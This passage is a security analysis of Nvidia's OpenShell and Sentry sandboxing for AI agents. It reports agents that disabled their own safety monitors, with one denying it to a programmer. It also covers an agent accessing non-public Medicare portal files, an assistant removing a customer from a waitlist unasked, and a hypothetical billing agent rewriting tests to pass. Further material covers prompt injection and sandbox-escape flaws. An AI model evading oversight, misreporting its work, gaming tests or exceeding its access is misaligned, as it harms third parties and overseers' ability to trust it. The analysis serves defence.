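| Failure | What should act first | What backs it up | What the operator has to configure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading secrets | File rules, and placeholders for keys | Limits on where data can go; Argus's reports of opened files | `hard_requirement`; no real keys in readable folders |
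| Sending data to an unapproved address | The supervisor | Tower, then a firewall beyond the card | A short list of destinations in both layers; a ceiling if approval is automatic |
| Gaining privileges | The sandbox's user identity and seccomp filter | A microVM's own kernel, then Sentry | The microVM; prompt kernel updates; a quarantine rule |
| Misusing a permitted service | The supervisor's content rules | Limits on the key at the service; human approval | Narrow methods and paths; review of actions that are hard to undo |
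| Following planted instructions | Limits on what a misled agent can do | Sentry's classifiers; human approval | Separate agents for private data and untrusted material |
| Working from a mistaken policy | The policy prover | Limits on the key at the service; a second reviewer | A ceiling that someone else writes |

### When an agent exceeds its access

File rules hide the keys the billing agent doesn't need, and placeholders replace the keys it does use. Neither measure protects a secret in material the agent has to read, such as a password a developer left in the billing code. The default file policy in Nvidia's June guide also let agents read the sandbox's `/etc` and `/var/log` folders, so operators shouldn't build real keys into a sandbox image. Once an agent has read a secret, the main protection left is the limit on where it can send data.

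The supervisor and Tower can each refuse a connection to an unapproved address. The second check helps if the first one breaks, but not if both apply the same bad rule. If each layer failed to enforce its rules once in 1,000 attempts, and the failures were independent, both would fail together about once in a million attempts. But if one destination in 100 were on the approved list by mistake, and the operator had copied the list to Tower, both layers would allow every connection to that destination. The company would then gain more from having a second person check the list than from adding a third layer.

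The layers may also share software. In June, OpenShell's network proxy used Open Policy Agent, the same rule engine that Tower uses, so a flaw in that engine could have affected both. OpenShell's adoption of Cedar should reduce the overlap.

Extra layers help most against an agent that gains privileges, because the layers that contain it work in different ways. An agent that gets past the sandbox's limits through a kernel flaw would still be inside its microVM. If it also reached the host, Sentry could cut its connections from the server's BlueField-4 card. But OpenShell doesn't select the microVM by default, and Sentry requires a BlueField-4, so a company that accepts the defaults on servers without that card has neither protection.

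### When the access itself is the problem

A customer could write a ticket that tells the billing agent to attach other customers' invoices to its reply. This is called prompt injection, an attack in which the agent follows instructions in text it should treat only as information. No layer in the design reliably prevents such text from misleading the model. The attack still fails if the agent can't open other customers' invoices, but if it can open them and reply to tickets, the policy permits every step of the attack.

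In a setup guide for agents that use OpenShell, Nvidia lists prompt injection and unintended actions among the remaining risks and tells users to add security measures suited to their own threats.

In an early-2026 review, the security company Trend Micro called OpenShell's isolation "a genuine architectural win" but pointed out that a compromised agent could still pass bad material to every agent that relies on its work. OpenShell has since gained MCP rules that can restrict which tools an agent calls, but they don't establish whether another agent's answer is true.

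Policies can also be wrong when no attacker is involved. Five of the six common mistakes listed in Nvidia's June guide give an agent more access than it needs, for example by leaving traffic uninspected or letting any program use a connection. A carefully written ceiling would catch several of these. But if one person writes both the ceiling and the policy, both may contain the same misunderstanding. A limit on the GitHub key is a better safeguard because GitHub enforces it regardless of what the OpenShell policy permits.

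### The Medicare portal

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologizes for a June incident in which its models, during internal training and evaluation, accessed Australian government websites in unauthorized ways. According to Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI discovered this in August but told the authorities only in September, through a general email address.

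One of the sites was a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The government said an OpenAI agent had accessed public and non-public files there (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) adds that the model was researching healthcare costs and that much of the portal's data is public. OpenAI says the model reached aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. OpenAI and the government both said there was no evidence that the model accessed patient records.

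Nobody appears to have replayed the incident on Nvidia's architecture, so whether it would have prevented the incident is a matter of judgment. If the agent's policy had left out the portal, the supervisor would have refused the connection. But an agent that researches healthcare costs needs many sources, and its operator would probably approve an official statistics site. Under Nvidia's workspace design, an agent with no private data would probably belong in the public workspace, which allows broad internet access. That arrangement protects the operator's data but does much less to protect the owners of the websites the agent visits.

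Read-only rules would have been more useful. They would probably have stopped the agent from writing files, if it did write any, but an agent can sometimes reach a non-public file through a request that looks like an ordinary read. Limiting the agent to the portal's public pages would have closed that gap, provided someone knew beforehand which pages were public.

The architecture might have helped most by shortening the delay. OpenShell's logs and Sentry's records would have given investigators an account of the agent's requests that didn't depend on the agent. Someone at OpenAI would still have had to look at them and tell the right people. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays in Canberra, which monitoring hardware would not have shortened.

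### The agents that weakened their monitors

On 20 October, the day before Nvidia's Berlin announcement, OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents had weakened the systems that monitored them (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, The Korea Times, 2026). On 3 October, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system, after someone had told it not to send messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later, an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed its monitor while copying code from another project, then told a programmer that it hadn't.

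Zorz (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that both agents were doing routine coding work. OpenAI had also found several cases in which agents launched software with monitoring turned off. It has not determined whether the agents followed their instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

These cases are the best argument for Nvidia's design. The agents could change their monitors from inside the environment where they were working, which out-of-band monitoring is meant to prevent. An agent inside an OpenShell sandbox has no direct access to the supervisor, and if it starts a program without that program's usual monitoring, the sandbox's limits still apply. Sentry's records would also have shown that the denial was false. None of this depends on why the agent acted, which is valuable when even the company that trained the model can't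 explain the agent's behavior.

The design would have helped less if the billing agent's job had included changing the monitoring software. Separate hardware protects the running monitor, but not the source code and settings from which the company will deploy the next version. If the agent could edit the repository that holds its own policy, it could loosen the rules for its next sandbox without touching the supervisor. The company would have to deny the agent access to that repository or require a person to review every change to it.

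### Agents on the open web

Cutting off live internet access would contain an AI laboratory's agents, but the laboratory would then be unable to test how well they use real websites.

OpenShell also allows partial access, such as letting an agent read approved sites but blocking it from submitting forms or changing anything. This would probably stop many unwanted actions, but a laboratory testing how well a model uses the open web can't list every site in advance. It would have to choose between a realistic test and a well-contained one, or build copies of the websites.

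In its October post on Sentry, Nvidia notes that in recent incidents agents got around security controls while pursuing their assigned goals. Operators should therefore treat repeated refusals as a reason to pause the agent, not only as evidence that the rules are working.

### Permitted actions that are wrong

Nvidia opens the same post by observing that an agent can complete its assignment and still cross a security boundary. An agent can also do the wrong thing while staying within every boundary, because access rules determine only what it can reach, not whether a permitted action is right.

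An Australian case illustrates the difference. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber-intelligence agency, commented on an AI assistant that had booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. According to ASD (2026), the assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. The user had asked for a booking but hadn't explicitly approved either action.

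If the booking system used a separate request for removing someone from a waiting list, an OpenShell content rule could have refused it. But an early booking might differ from an ordinary one only in its date, which a rule about methods and paths would not examine. The limit on early bookings belonged in the gym's own system.

The billing agent could also fail in a way that is even harder to notice. If asked to fix a rounding error, it might change a test to expect the wrong total instead of correcting the calculation. It would use only approved files and programs, and all the tests would pass. An operator could prevent this by keeping the tests outside the agent's writable folder, but the agent might still write code that passes the tests and gets other invoices wrong.

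Nvidia's approach to agent mistakes is to keep permissions narrow, monitor the agent's behavior and have people approve important actions. Narrow permissions are the most dependable measure because they reduce the damage whatever the cause of the mistake. They can't remove the risk, since an agent with permission to correct an invoice can also introduce errors into it.

Monitoring behavior is harder to rely on. Nvidia says Sentry validates that an agent follows its "designed intent", but Sentry has to infer this from traffic and the host's memory. An agent may send the same network requests whether it corrects a test or falsifies it. A classifier that reads the code might detect the difference, though Nvidia doesn't appear to have published accuracy figures for this.

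Reading the model's reasoning could help, but only to the extent that the model writes down what it is doing and why. Nvidia's principle is that an agent should get more authority as its reasoning becomes more visible, so a capable model that shows little of its reasoning would get less.

A person can judge whether an action is right if they understand the work and have time to check it. Brenner Axiom's *NVIDIA's OpenShell* cites a warning in Nvidia's own research that developers get used to approval prompts and stop reading them. It therefore makes sense to save approval for actions that are hard to reverse. Asking before the assistant removed the other gym customer would have been more useful than asking repeatedly about reading the class timetable.

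In September, Nvidia attributed the escapes from AI laboratories' test environments to a combination of tools, time and ambiguous instructions. Its architecture can restrict the tools, and an expiry date can limit the time. Whoever assigns the task still has to give clear instructions and check the result.

### Disclosed vulnerabilities

The layers can also fail because of faults in Nvidia's own code. On 25 August, Nvidia disclosed 18 flaws in OpenShell and NemoClaw, the package for setting up an always-on assistant. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reports that six were in OpenShell, including two critical ones. The four most serious were:

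| Flaw | What it could allow | Severity, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-65093 | Escape from the sandbox on Linux | 9.9 |
| CVE-2026-65083 | Forbidden input to the interface that creates sandboxes | 9.9 |
| CVE-2026-65092 | Requests that get around HTTP content rules on Linux | 8.5 |
| CVE-2026-65091 | Operating-system commands from a malicious gateway | Rated high |

The 8.5 score comes from CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65092* (2026). NIST's *CVE-2026-65091 Detail* (2026) gives Nvidia's description of the gateway flaw but no NIST score.

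These flaws affected the parts of OpenShell that are supposed to enforce policy. A company could have written a good policy, checked it with the prover and still had an agent exceed it. Tower applies its own rules, so it might have refused some of the requests that got around the HTTP rules, but Nvidia hadn't yet launched Sentry.

The sandbox escape mainly endangered early users. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) lists only versions up to 0.0.33 as affected, and Nvidia's documentation includes versions as late as 0.0.116 before the 0.1 series. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) shows that the flaw was not in the US government's catalog of flaws attackers are known to have exploited on the day of the disclosure, but that was too early to be very reassuring. In *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026), the Canadian government's Cyber Centre advised installing the updates.

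eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* describes a flaw from the same bulletin that let a malicious webpage reach the local server running an agent's model and alter the model. That server ran below the layer that OpenShell controls. The sandbox would still have confined the agent, but an attacker could have influenced everything the agent did with its permitted access. Companies that run their own models need to protect them as carefully as their agents.

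Critical flaws are common in young software, and it is better for Nvidia to disclose and fix them than to leave them for attackers, but they make prompt updates essential. Agent Security Index notes that version 0.1.7 replaced several vulnerable third-party components but also changed the format of OpenShell's audit logs. After installing it, operators should check that their company's security system can still read the logs, because otherwise the update could stop alerts.

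### Outside tests

Red Hat's July experiment is the most informative hands-on test of OpenShell by another company, but it predates the supervisor's move out of the sandbox. Trend Micro's review is even older and assesses the design without reporting an attack on it.

The 0.1 series doesn't appear to have had a public, independent security audit. Sentry also seems to have had no outside test, which is less surprising because Nvidia doesn't expect to make it available until early 2027.

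Testers could extend Red Hat's method to the whole architecture by running the same attacks with OpenShell alone, with a microVM added and then with Sentry added, and recording which layer stopped each attack. They should also include tasks in which the agent has all the access it needs to do harm, and count how often anyone notices.
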